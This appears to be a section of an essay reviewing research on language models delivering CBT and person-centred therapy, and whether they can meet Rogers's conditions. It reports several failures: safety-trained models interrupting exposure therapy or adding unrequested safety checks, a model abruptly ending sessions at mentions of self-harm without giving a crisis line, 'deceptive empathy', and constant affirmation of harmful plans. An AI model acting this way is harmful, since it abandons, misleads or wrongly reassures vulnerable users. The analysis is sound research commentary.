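Person-centred therapists have traditionally been wary of diagnosis. Rogers thought it unnecessary, and he objected that it makes an expert the judge of the client's life, which can leave the client more dependent on experts. On his view, the woman on the platform needs someone to understand her fear, and the label "OCD" could shift the therapist's attention from her to the disorder.

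Even so, a person-centred therapist is assessing something most of the time. The therapist has to judge whether they are in contact with the client, whether a reflection was accurate, and whether the client feels accepted, and corrects those judgements as the client reacts. The therapist also has to consider whether this is the right therapy for the person. These judgements don't require a manual of disorders, but the therapist does have to notice things that the client hasn't pointed out.

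The woman on the platform keeps coming back to the same question. A therapist who had never heard of ERP could still notice this, feel the urge to comfort her, and say so openly, which would be consistent with Rogers's condition of genuineness. The conversation could then move from whether she is dangerous to what happens when she asks. The therapist might also conclude that she needs a specialist and help her find one. A model that skips assessment because person-centred therapy supposedly doesn't need it would miss both opportunities.

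## How well language models carry out CBT techniques

Language models can now produce most CBT techniques in recognisable form. They are worse at fitting a technique to the client, and some models cut short treatments that only work if the client stays distressed for a while.

### The techniques and how raters score them

The unemployed man who avoids his sister's calls would probably encounter most of the main CBT techniques within a month or two. After he and the therapist have set the agenda, the therapist relies on Socratic questioning, asking questions that lead him to examine a belief for himself instead of telling him it is wrong.

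Cognitive restructuring applies this questioning to a particular thought. *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into exploration, evaluation and substitution. The client identifies the thought, questions whether it is true, and then replaces it with one that is better supported. The man might conclude that he can't know what his sister thinks because he hasn't spoken to her since the spring.

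Behavioural activation treats depression by changing what the client does. If the man has stopped going out, he has fewer chances to enjoy or achieve anything, which lowers his mood and makes going out even harder. The therapist helps him schedule small activities and do them even when he doesn't feel like it. Exposure, which the woman on the platform needs, treats fear by having the client face what they fear without escaping. Clients can practise any of these techniques between sessions as homework.

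The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) has 11 items, each scored from 0 to 6. Six cover general therapeutic skills: agenda, feedback, understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and pacing. The other five are closer to CBT: guided discovery (which includes Socratic questioning), focusing on key thoughts and behaviours, strategy for change, application of CBT techniques, and homework. Behavioural activation and exposure have no items of their own, so raters judge them under strategy and application. A total of 40 out of 66 conventionally indicates competence. A therapist with full marks for general skills would have 36 points and could reach 40 with very little CBT.

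Raters also agree least about some of the skills that matter most. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), two licensed CBT practitioners scored simulated sessions. Their agreement on the sessions they both rated was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.72 for pacing and 0.70 for homework, but only 0.35 for application of CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery. Raters apparently find it much easier to agree on whether a therapist set homework than on whether the therapist's questions helped the client discover anything. Like the psychologists' disagreement about formulations, this counts against the claim that CBT is easy to audit.

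### Single replies and short exercises

Models do best at writing a single reply. In *Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression*, Napiwotzki, Laue and colleagues (2025) compared six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus, with eight trainee psychotherapists at a German medical school. Each model and trainee responded to the same ten scenes from therapy, such as a patient crying after failing to complete a difficult task. Two licensed psychotherapists rated the responses from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

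The models averaged 3.31 for adherence to the therapy and the trainees 2.79. The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop on behavioural activation and had five weeks to study the materials, while the models received the same materials in their prompts. Both groups' adherence scores rose, to 3.96 for the models and 3.54 for the trainees. The gap in empathy was wider on the second test, with the models averaging 4.35 and the trainees 3.64.

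The trainees wrote their answers by hand against a time limit, which probably made the answers worse. A bigger limitation is that behavioural activation mostly succeeds or fails after the session, depending on whether the client does the planned activity, such as going for a walk. A reply to an invented patient can't test whether the model would suggest an activity that the particular patient would do, or whether its follow-up the next week would reveal that the patient hadn't done it.

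Cognitive restructuring in written exercises seems to be easier still. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models 146 exercises, each describing a client's situation and an unhelpful thought. The models had to write a challenge to the thought and a more balanced alternative. Three other models judged the answers, and the overall scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1. But no client takes part in these exercises, and in CBT the client would normally work out the alternative thought. A model can score highly by supplying it immediately, which a CBT supervisor might well criticise.

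Wang and colleagues built CRBot, a GPT-4 chatbot for cognitive restructuring, using a prompt they had designed with five mental health professionals. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 had 95 conversations with it. Four other professionals reviewed the conversations and found that CRBot followed the steps of restructuring, asked Socratic questions and conversed naturally.

The same reviewers criticised CRBot for leading questions, evaluative language, giving advice, excessive positivity, and sometimes misunderstanding how the user felt. Leading questions are easy to miss in an audit. If the chatbot asks the man "Isn't it more likely that your sister misses you?", the question looks Socratic but already contains the conclusion he is meant to reach. CRBot also wrote an average of 248 words per conversation, compared with the users' 94. This may have made it harder for users to reach their own conclusions,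 though the word counts alone don't prove that it wrote too much.

CRBot's users had mild symptoms on average because the researchers had excluded anyone with severe distress. The team also checked the conversations several times a day and could step in. These conditions are more favourable than those of someone using a general chatbot alone, who may be severely distressed and has nobody monitoring the conversation.

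### Whole sessions

The most detailed comparison of full human and model sessions is *Therapy as an NLP Task*, by Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues, published in final form in October 2026. The human sessions came from Cheeseburger Therapy, an online service where laypeople with 25 to 40 hours of training offer single CBT sessions by text. Seven of these peer counsellors spent 18 months refining a prompt to make a model follow the manual they use. They tested the prompt in 110 sessions about their own problems and discussed the results in 60 weekly meetings.

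The researchers then took 27 real sessions that clients had agreed to make public. They kept the clients' messages and used GPT-4 with the final prompt to write new counsellor replies. Three licensed clinical psychologists compared the two versions of each session without being told which was human.

The model followed CBT more closely than the human counsellors did. It set a clear agenda, stayed on topic and explained more of the ideas behind the therapy, while the counsellors tended to wander. But the model also lectured clients, picking out a thinking error itself and presenting the solution, whereas the counsellors more often asked clients to find their own. One psychologist compared the model's sessions to painting by numbers, but considered this a normal first stage for human trainees too.

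One client had panic attacks and mentioned, at different points, a child and the values of his culture. The human counsellor asked whether the child had arrived recently, and learned that the man had just become a father and felt new expectations. The counsellor could then choose alternative thoughts that respected his culture and religion. The model had the same details but didn't ask how they were connected. More generally, the psychologists found that it treated everything a client disclosed as equally important. The researchers judged the human sessions moderately effective but uneven, and the model's sessions less effective overall.

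An obvious weakness of the design is that the clients' messages were replies to a different counsellor, so no client could object to a lecture from the model or open up in response to a good question. When the model failed to ask a follow-up question that the human had asked, the researchers left out the client's answer, which was fair but left less client material in the model's sessions. Because of these constraints, they did not report total CTRS scores. The human counsellors were not qualified therapists, and they also made serious mistakes. One told a client that self-harm was a common response to stress.

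*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on the same project and identifies 15 ethical risks in five groups: lack of contextual understanding, poor therapeutic collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and lack of safety and crisis management. The first group includes applying a method rigidly. In several sessions, for example, the model classified quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. Both analyses used the same counsellors, psychologists and sessions, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

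"Deceptive empathy" is the researchers' term for phrases such as "I hear you" or "I understand" that create a false sense of emotional connection. It is hard to avoid, as a comparison with human counsellors shows. One counsellor gained a great deal of credibility with an isolated client by describing similar experiences, which a model could do only by inventing them. The researchers didn't measure what clients believed about the model, so it is unclear from their evidence how often people are deceived when they know they are talking to a machine.

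Results from live sessions are more favourable to models. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one CBT session each with a chatbot. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions but struggle* that the sessions lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move from building rapport to understanding the problem, then to a technique, then to a close. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, also called the CTRS.

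The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1 out of 66, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in the earlier studies that Herbener and colleagues pooled. The difference was statistically significant but modest (d = −0.30, in standard deviations). Against the six high-quality studies, it shrank to −0.08 and was not significant. The chatbot did better than the therapists in the five medium-quality studies (d = 0.52). Most of the human advantage must therefore come from the weakest studies.

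This comparison is indirect. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot and read transcripts instead of watching recordings, and the therapists in the earlier studies may have had more difficult clients. Herbener also told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness. For someone using a model alone, the variation between sessions matters at least as much as the average, because the chatbot reached the competence threshold in only 30 of the 65 sessions and a user has no practical way to tell whether theirs was one of them.

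The two research teams appear to disagree about what models are good at. Iftikhar's psychologists found the model structured but cold, while Herbener's raters scored the chatbot above human therapists on empathy, validation and collaboration, and below them on CBT technique. This is probably partly because the teams compared the models with different people. Iftikhar's team used chatty volunteers, who set a high standard for rapport and a low one for structure. Herbener's used professional CBT therapists, who are likely to do the reverse. Herbener's chatbot was also talking to people who could reply to what it wrote.

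In both studies, though, the model had trouble finding the belief that mattered most and helping the particular client examine it. Because the designs are so different, this shared finding is better evidence than either study's result alone.

### When the treatment requires distress

Prolonged exposure is a CBT treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In its central exercise, the client recounts the trauma in detail, as if it were happening now, while the therapist says little except to encourage the client and ask for distress ratings. The client gradually learns that the memory is bearable. Soothing the client at the worst moment interferes with this learning, much as reassurance does in OCD.

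Safety training rewards a model for calming distressed people and directing them to help, which is nearly the opposite of what exposure therapy requires. This training is sensible for most conversations, but Suhas and colleagues argue that it makes models bad at exposure. They took 250 moments from simulated exposure sessions, had GPT-5.4 sort them by severity, and asked four models for the therapist's next reply. Three judge models then scored several aspects of each reply, including whether it acknowledged the client's distress and whether it followed the treatment protocol. The table gives the scores for following the protocol, from 0 to 1.

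| Model | Routine (12 cases) | Distress (57) | Near crisis (175) | Imminent risk (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The steep drop in the last column is based on six cases. The paper also gives conflicting scores, 0.72 and 0.33, for how therapeutically appropriate Sonnet's replies were in those cases. The decline between the two middle columns is smaller but much better supported. Scores for acknowledging distress stayed at 0.90 or higher in the near-crisis cases, so a test of empathy alone would have missed the problem.

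In one case, a client is reliving a car crash, frozen and facing oncoming traffic. Under the protocol, the therapist should only ask for a distress rating. Qwen instead told the client that they were safe in the room and should take a slow breath. In another case, a client recalls being held hostage, and Gemini advised following the instructions of the authorities on the scene, as though the siege were still going on. The words "you are safe" appeared in between 34% and 42% of replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini, but in under 2% of those from GPT-OSS.

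Suhas and colleagues then took 29 ordinary cognitive restructuring exercises, on subjects such as housework and sleep, and added a sentence in which the client mentions something more serious, such as thoughts of self-harm. Sonnet's overall score fell from 0.96 to 0.84. It usually completed the exercise but added a check on the client's safety, and the judges flagged such additions in 31% of cases. GPT-OSS's score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, often because it left the exercise unfinished. Qwen's and Gemini's scores hardly changed.

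The paper presents this as the same failure in both treatments, but its results don't fit that description well. Qwen and Gemini interrupted exposure badly but had no trouble with restructuring. Sonnet was the best of the four at exposure and the only one to add safety checks to restructuring at any notable rate. Suhas and colleagues attribute GPT-OSS's unfinished answers to avoidance of distressing content, but it also left 8% of the ordinary exercises unfinished, so it may be a less capable model. Safety training is a plausible explanation, particularly for the exposure results, but the researchers haven't isolated it as the cause because they didn't compare any model with a version of itself that lacked it.

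No clinician scored any of the replies, and the judge models disagreed widely about exposure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90. Suhas and colleagues think Opus recognised the treatment as exposure while GPT-5.4 treated it as a supportive chat. They may be right, but it would take human experts to settle it.

It is also unclear whether the models were wrong. If a client mentioned thoughts of self-harm during an exercise about housework, most therapists would want to ask about them. Counting that question as interference makes more sense if somebody else is responsible for the client's safety. A therapist who keeps a client inside a traumatic memory has assessed the client beforehand, can see how they are coping, and can stop. A model working alone has none of these safeguards. Breaking off the exposure ruins the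 treatment, but continuing might be worse, and better training would not remove that dilemma. Perhaps a model shouldn't conduct exposure for trauma on its own.

In the sessions that Iftikhar and colleagues generated, the model abruptly ended the conversation when a client mentioned depression, self-harm or suicide. The psychologists agreed that it shouldn't try to treat these clients, but objected that it left distressed people without even a crisis line number. They thought this did more harm than the session had done good.

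### Whether more training helps

TherapyGym is an attempt to train the missing skills into a model. Huang and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model that mostly offered general validation when they asked it to act as a CBT therapist. It conducted thousands of short sessions with simulated patients, five replies from each side, and a judge model scored every session. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to produce the kinds of reply that had scored well. The reward for a session was:

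R = (sum of nine CTRS scores) ÷ 6 − 0.1 × (number of safety violations)

The nine scores exclude guided discovery and application of CBT techniques because the human raters agreed so poorly on them. The four violations are giving medical advice and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or a client's difficulty in functioning. The penalty for one violation equals the loss of 0.6 of a point on a single CTRS item, which seems very little for ignoring a crisis. Even so, removing the penalty raised the rate of violations after training from 0.13 to 0.43, according to the judge model.

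CBT practitioners then rated 20 sessions from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57. Agenda setting rose from 0.04 to 0.48 and focusing on key thoughts from 0.13 to 0.67. Homework improved from 0.01 to 0.36 but was still the weakest skill. The average rate of safety violations they recorded fell from 0.38 to 0.20. After training, the model failed to address a crisis in a fifth of the sessions, down from half, but was no better at addressing abuse.

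Training can therefore teach a model much of the CBT behaviour it lacks. An average of 0.57 corresponds to about 38 out of 66, just under the usual threshold and close to the score of Herbener's chatbot, though the two studies used different patients and raters. Some larger models reach this level with prompting alone. The judge model scored o3-mini at 0.65 and the trained Qwen model at 0.59, which suggests that the training mainly brought a small model up to the standard of larger ones.

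A model trained on a rating scale may learn to score higher without becoming a better therapist. Huang and colleagues found that adding CBT jargon or extra length to replies didn't raise the scores, and that the improvement carried over to other simulated patients and to the two skills left out of the reward. But the same judge gave an average of only 0.41 to real sessions that others had labelled high quality. A small model that scores higher is unlikely to be a better therapist than those clinicians, so the judge probably rewards explicit CBT steps, which a good session may not contain, especially if the clinician was practising something else. Simulated patients also don't live through the week between sessions, so nobody knows whether a real client would have done the homework.

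### Which failures are specific to CBT

Interrupting exposure, supplying the client's balanced thought for them, and forgetting homework are failures of CBT technique. A model doing person-centred therapy can't make them in the same form, because that therapy has no exposure exercises or homework. The model's habit of reassuring people would affect both therapies, but it would do more harm during exposure, where one soothing sentence can undo the benefit of what the client has just endured.

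The model failed the new father in a different way. It misapplied CBT techniques because it didn't work out what mattered to him. In a person-centred session, the same weakness would also lead it to reflect the wrong part of what he said, which is probably a milder mistake but harder to notice. Choosing person-centred therapy would therefore reduce some of the consequences of poor adaptation without making the model better at understanding him.

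Most of the remaining failures could occur in any kind of therapy. The psychologists in Iftikhar's study saw the model agree with unhealthy beliefs, miss signs of depression that clients hadn't named, and abandon people who mentioned self-harm. Deceptive empathy is probably a greater problem for person-centred therapy than for CBT, because person-centred therapy depends on the therapist being genuine.

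## Whether a language model can meet Rogers's conditions

The argument for person-centred delivery is that a language model can supply what the therapy needs. Rogers stated those needs most precisely in a 1957 paper, *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change*. He argued that the client will change for the better if his six conditions exist and continue over a period of time, and that nothing else is required. Techniques matter only as ways of conveying the conditions to the client. A therapist can reflect a feeling perfectly and still show no understanding, as the young minister discovered. Rogers offered all this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and predicted that the more fully a therapist met the conditions, the more the client would change.

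One of Rogers's six conditions is that the client is vulnerable or anxious, and many chatbot users are. The other five are psychological contact, congruence, unconditional positive regard, empathy, and the client's perception of the regard and empathy. Fares Ahmad and Nelson Phillips, who work on technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB), compare AI therapy with each condition in a forthcoming book chapter. UCSB Technology Management has published a summary of the chapter.

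### The conditions one by one

Rogers's condition of psychological contact requires only that each person make some difference to the other's experience, even if neither notices it. Ahmad and Phillips think that users engage very well with AI, but that it can't engage with them in the same way because it isn't conscious. A user's words affect everything the model writes next, but if the model has no experience, they can't make the kind of difference Rogers meant. Ahmad and Phillips also note that people tell AI more because it can't think about them as a person would, so one of the model's advantages may come from failing to meet this condition.

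Congruence is the hardest condition for a model to meet. Rogers meant that the therapist is aware of what they feel and doesn't put up a facade. A therapist who is afraid of a client, or too preoccupied to listen properly, can still be congruent if they admit it to themselves. Rogers didn't want therapists to announce every feeling, but he wanted them not to deceive the client about themselves, and to talk about a feeling if it was getting in the way of acceptance or empathy.

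Ahmad and Phillips conclude that a model can't be congruent if congruence requires an inner state. If congruence means consistency and transparency, they think AI may even have an advantage, since it doesn't burn out or have personal biases. The claim about bias is too generous, given that Iftikhar and colleagues found unfair discrimination among the risks of model counsellors. Consistency is also different from congruence. A therapist who admits to being distracted one week is inconsistent but still congruent, and a call-centre script is a facade however consistently it is followed. Transparency is closer to what Rogers wanted. A model that tells users it is a program without feelings isn't deceiving them about itself, but it would have to stop using phrases like "I hear you".

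Some AI researchers have changed the definition of congruence more drastically. *E-THER* (2025), a dataset for training empathic AI, treats it as consistency between a person's words and nonverbal cues. This can be measured from video, but a good actor would meet the definition without feeling what they expressed.

A better substitute might be to call a model congruent if its reply matches the computations that produced it. A congruent model would then never praise a plan it had internally classified as dangerous. This would be closer to honesty than to genuineness, but it would serve part of the condition's purpose.

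Ahmad and Phillips say that AI excels at unconditional positive regard because developers design it to be supportive and non-judgemental. They add that its support can affirm harmful ideas or plans because it can't reflect on what it is doing. But Rogers's concept of regard doesn't include endorsing a client's plans, so a model that endorses everything isn't showing too much of it.

In 1957, Rogers defined empathy as sensing the client's private world as if it were one's own, without losing the "as if". Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, divide empathy into three parts: recognising what someone feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. They expect AI to do well at recognition but think it cannot share feelings or care. How much this matters depends on which parts Rogers thought therapy required. His 1957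 definition is mostly about understanding, which a model has the best chance of supplying, but Rubin and colleagues read his later work as requiring the therapist to take part in the client's emotions.

The last condition, that the client perceives the therapist's regard and empathy, looks the easiest to meet. Ahmad and Phillips say that many clients perceive AI as genuine, empathic and accepting, at least in some contexts. In *The Theory of Psychotherapy* (1959), Rogers required the client to perceive only regard and empathic understanding, "at least to a minimal degree". This sets a low threshold for the model on regard and empathy. But a convincing appearance of genuineness doesn't satisfy any of the conditions, because Rogers required the therapist to actually be congruent.

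### Whether the therapist's experience has to be real

On one reading of Rogers's theory, clients change because of what they perceive, so a sufficiently convincing model could be enough. Rogers gave this reading some support when he observed that clients can't perceive attitudes directly and must infer them from the therapist's words and behaviour. On another reading, the therapist must actually have the attitudes, and a model only imitates them.

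The encounter reading is clearly the right interpretation of Rogers. He wrote that the therapist *experiences* regard and empathy, and he listed the client's perception of them as a further condition. If perception were enough, he would have had no reason to list the others. But Rogers may have been wrong about what is necessary. If clients reliably changed with a therapist who felt nothing, the natural conclusion would be that not all of his conditions are necessary.

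Sherry Peng defends the encounter reading from personal experience in The Person-Centered Journal (2026). Peng describes being like a sheet of paper folded over and over, then gradually unfolding while practising empathy with another learner. Conversations with AI never deepened in that way, even after Peng gave it person-centred theory. Peng kept wondering whether the AI said things only because it was programmed to assume they were welcome, and Peng didn't much care how it reacted. Its acceptance also began to lose meaning because it was "a universal acceptance that never withholds".

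This is one person's reflection, from someone already committed to the approach, so it can't show how most clients would respond. But Peng agrees that AI can grasp words and refrain from judging, and still didn't *feel* accepted. For a client like Peng, the model doesn't meet Rogers's conditions even on the perception reading, where only the client's perception matters.

The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair gives a more general argument. According to Kreitmair (2025), in *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, patients are entitled to expect recognition from a clinician. She takes this idea from Hegel, and it means treating someone as a subject whose reasons count. She argues that recognition has three requirements:

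- It must be voluntary. If you dangle someone off a skyscraper until they call you an equal, they haven't recognised you.
- It must come from something capable of consciousness, because recognising people involves imagining their perspective, and she thinks nothing could imagine unconsciously without having first done so consciously.
- It must be mutual. A patient can wrong a nurse by insulting her, but can't wrong a chatbot.

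Kreitmair applies the same reasoning to unconditional positive regard, arguing that opening up to a counsellor means risking disapproval, and that only someone who could have disapproved can accept you. Imogen Mayhew objected in Counselling Directory that non-judgement means nothing from a thing that can't feel. Kreitmair's argument depends less on the counsellor's ability to feel than on their freedom to disapprove.

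Some patients prefer chatbots because they feel less judged. Kreitmair replies that being vulnerable to judgement is part of what makes acceptance valuable. She also responds to the objection that a chatbot is better than a rushed clinician or none, arguing that staff shortages don't force health systems to offer inadequate care. This is a reasonable answer for a hospital, but it doesn't help someone who has nobody else to talk to tonight.

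One weakness in her argument is that chatbots do sometimes disagree with users or refuse their requests. She would presumably answer that this results from training, not choice, but that answer relies heavily on a disputed account of free choice. More importantly, her conclusion is about whether an encounter is good, and she says explicitly that useful results wouldn't make imitation recognition good enough. So even if her argument is entirely correct, it doesn't settle whether a person would get better, or be harmed, by talking to a model.

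Rubin and colleagues think a model's empathy can't convey that the recipient is important, a claim that is easier to test. People have limited time and emotional energy, so when they give them to you, they show that you matter to them. A model gives up nothing by being empathetic, and it would respond as warmly to anyone else.

Most therapists seem to side with the encounter reading. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments from 354 mental health professionals in 25 countries. The most prominent theme was that AI can't replace the therapeutic relationship, and some comments called what it offers a hollow imitation of a relationship. The respondents were a convenience sample, and therapists have an obvious interest in not being replaced. Blease and colleagues say that therapists' acceptance of AI for paperwork but not for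 therapy rests partly on evidence and partly on professional assumption.

The best reply is that whether the recipient feels comforted and understood matters more than whether the empathy is real, a view Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) describe in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Human therapists have bad days and sometimes fake interest, and their clients may still benefit. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, add that empathy is an interaction between two parties as well as an inner experience of one of them, so the recipient could benefit even when the other party is artificial. This reply suggests that some of Rogers's conditions may not matter, which is an empirical claim, but it doesn't show that a model meets them.

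### How people rate empathy from models

Ovsyannikova and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of 556 participants. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared two written replies to each, one from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment (247 participants), the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 on a five-point compassion scale, and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. The gap was 0.83 points when participants didn't know who had written each reply and 0.38 when they did.

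Comparisons with therapists have given similar results. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, participants rated replies on the "common factors" of therapy, the qualities that different therapies share. ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12. The difference is only 1.6 points, but the standardised effect is very large (d = 1.63), probably because the researchers combined ratings across many cases, which reduces the variation.

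Whether people believe a human or an AI wrote a reply affects how they respond to it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies. AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that the "human" had used AI gave lower ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about the person, the two parts of empathy that a model is supposed to lack.

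In each of four studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to a situation, then received a reply that actually came from that source. The table shows how often they chose a human, and how much higher they rated the AI replies on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
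| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 | Writers selected for empathy, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |
| 4 | 148 | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 for empathy, 0.26 for feeling heard |

The fourth study is the most relevant to therapy because participants described situations from their own lives, whereas in the first three they imagined themselves in invented ones. Its effects were small. Whether the reply came from AI explained about 6% of the variation in ratings of empathy and 4% in ratings of feeling heard.

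Participants preferred empathy from humans but then rated the AI replies more highly. They only read replies from the source they had chosen, so the comparison wasn't randomised. For example, people may have chosen AI for situations where less was at stake.

The third study reused replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. The AI's advantage was smaller than those researchers had found with labelled replies, even though the new scale was longer. This may be because people are harder to please when they imagine the trouble as their own. AI also had no robust advantage over good human writers in how connected participants felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed. Those ratings come closest to what Rogers meant by genuineness.

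In all four studies, participants thought more effort had gone into the AI replies, and the more effort they perceived, the more heard they felt. This goes against the idea that empathy from a model seems to take little effort. Wenger and colleagues admit that participants may have been answering as if the AI were human. Still, knowing that a machine wrote a reply doesn't seem to stop people from responding as though someone had taken trouble over it.

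Someone who opens ChatGPT knows it is AI, so the relevant results are those in which responses were labelled accurately. They range from rough equality, in an earlier experiment that Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite, to a moderate advantage for AI. Rogers required only that the client perceive regard and empathy to a minimal degree, so a model can probably meet that condition for many users, though not for people like Peng.

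### What ratings of single replies can't show

Rogers's conditions have to continue over time, but these experiments measured reactions to brief written replies. Writing a good paragraph of sympathy may be quite a different skill from staying with someone for ten sessions. In the experiments of Ovsyannikova and colleagues, raters found the crisis responders' replies no more compassionate than those of selected members of the public. It seems more likely that the test didn't measure the skills crisis responders are taught than that their training makes no difference, since they normally work by phone with a caller who responds.

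The ratings are also weak evidence of whether a reply showed an understanding of the person. In one situation from Wenger and colleagues' studies, you arrive at your parents' house to find that your father has died in his sleep, and almost anyone can tell what to be sympathetic about. The new father in Iftikhar and colleagues' sessions was harder to understand, because someone had to ask how the things he mentioned were connected. A formula that suits most bereaved people could get very high ratings and still be useless to the new father. The title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) suggests this is a real concern.

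People can also give high ratings to a reply that is bad for them. If a warm message told the woman on the platform that she would never hurt anyone, she would probably say that she felt comforted, cared for and validated, which are three of the ratings that Wenger and colleagues collected. The message would also reinforce her compulsion. Researchers have to follow clients over time to find out whether perceived empathy leads to improvement.

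### What is lost without genuineness

Suppose the unemployed man tells his therapist that he has written to his sister to end all contact and will post the letter tonight. A person-centred therapist won't advise him against sending it. But if unease about the letter is making it hard for the therapist to listen, congruence calls for saying so. The therapist might say, "I notice I'm worried as you say this, and I'd like to understand it better." The decision is still his, but he now knows that his therapist has doubts about the letter and accepts him no less.

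Congruence is one of the few ways a person-centred therapist can introduce disagreement, because the approach rules out advice, persuasion and interpretation. Without it, the therapist is left with warmth, acceptance and an effort to see things as the client does, and a client with a bad plan could easily mistake these for approval. Several professionals in Blease and colleagues' survey worried about this with AI, and saw its constant affirmation of whatever users say as a flaw in a therapist.

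A developer could tell the model to express concern when a plan sounds risky. This would probably help, and it may be the best substitute available. But it depends on the model detecting the risk, whereas a therapist can feel uneasy before knowing why. It is also unclear how users would respond. Peng doubted the model's kind remarks because they might just be programming, and could doubt its expressions of concern for the same reason. Other users might trust a machine's disagreement more, since it has nothing to gain. The experiments on AI empathy can't settle this, because the researchers asked for sympathetic replies, not disagreement.

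CBT depends less on the therapist's genuineness to correct mistakes. If the man rings his sister as homework and she is cruel to him, he has evidence that the model's formulation was wrong, whatever the model does or doesn't feel. Symptom scores can also give a warning, although they would mislead in the case of the woman on the platform. So a lack of genuineness probably reduces the safety of person-centred therapy more than that of CBT, which counts against the claim that person-centred therapy fails more mildly. It is hard to say how much less safe it becomes, because human therapists also keep quiet about their doubts, and nobody knows how often their congruence stops a client from doing something harmful.

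## Whether language models follow the client or take the lead

A person-centred therapist follows the client, so a language model that keeps taking the lead isn't delivering the therapy, however warm it sounds. General-purpose models usually take the lead by giving advice or asking one question after another. Developers can reduce both tendencies, but there is little evidence that a model can follow a real client through a long conversation.

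### One message and three replies

Suppose the unemployed man types: "My sister rang again last night. I watched the phone until it stopped, then I felt sick for an hour. She's probably only after the money I owe her."

A person-centred therapist might reply, "You watched it ring until it stopped, and then you felt sick for an hour." This restates only what the client has said, without asking a question or implying that he should have picked up. He can then talk about the sickness, the money or something else, or say that "sick" wasn't quite the right word.

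A CBT therapist might ask, "What was going through your mind while it was ringing?" This is mildly directive, because the therapist takes him back to one moment and asks for a thought when he has just described a feeling. The therapist already suspects that a thought lies behind the sickness, but leaves him to say what it was.

A general assistant would more typically write something like: "That sounds really stressful, and it's understandable to feel anxious when money is involved. Avoiding her calls may bring relief now, but it usually makes anxiety worse. You could text her first, suggest a repayment plan, and try some slow breathing before you ring. Would you like help drafting the text?"

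The model replaces the client's own word with "anxious", and "when money is involved" presents his guess about his sister as the explanation. "Avoiding" labels what he did, and "before you ring" implies that he will ring. The reply is directive despite the polite "could" and "would you like", because the model has already chosen the problem, explained it and supplied three solutions. If he answers the final question, the conversation will turn to the wording of a text message, and he may never return to the hour he spent feeling sick.

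### Why models give advice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably part of the reason language models take the lead. In RLHF, people compare possible replies to a message, and the model is trained to write more like the ones they prefer. A reply with an explanation and a plan looks more helpful than one that repeats what the user said, and for most requests it is. Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, point out that this training rewards the next reply, whereas therapy aims at change over many sessions, and that the people comparing replies usually have no relevant expertise. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing models before and after RLHF.

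Telling a model to act as a therapist may not help much. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) reports that models approach mental health scenarios mainly as problems to solve. When asked to play a therapist, they often adopted the diagnostic and analytical parts of the role, for example by interpreting ordinary difficulties as symptoms, and neglected the rest. The paper suggests that fixing this may require different training objectives.

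Researchers outside mental health have run into the same habit. *BayesBench* (2026), which tests how models revise their judgements during a conversation, had a model discuss a social conflict with a simulated user. The prompt told the model to respond with questions and reflections, and not to offer solutions or draft messages, because drafting would have derailed the conversation.

### What a chat window changes

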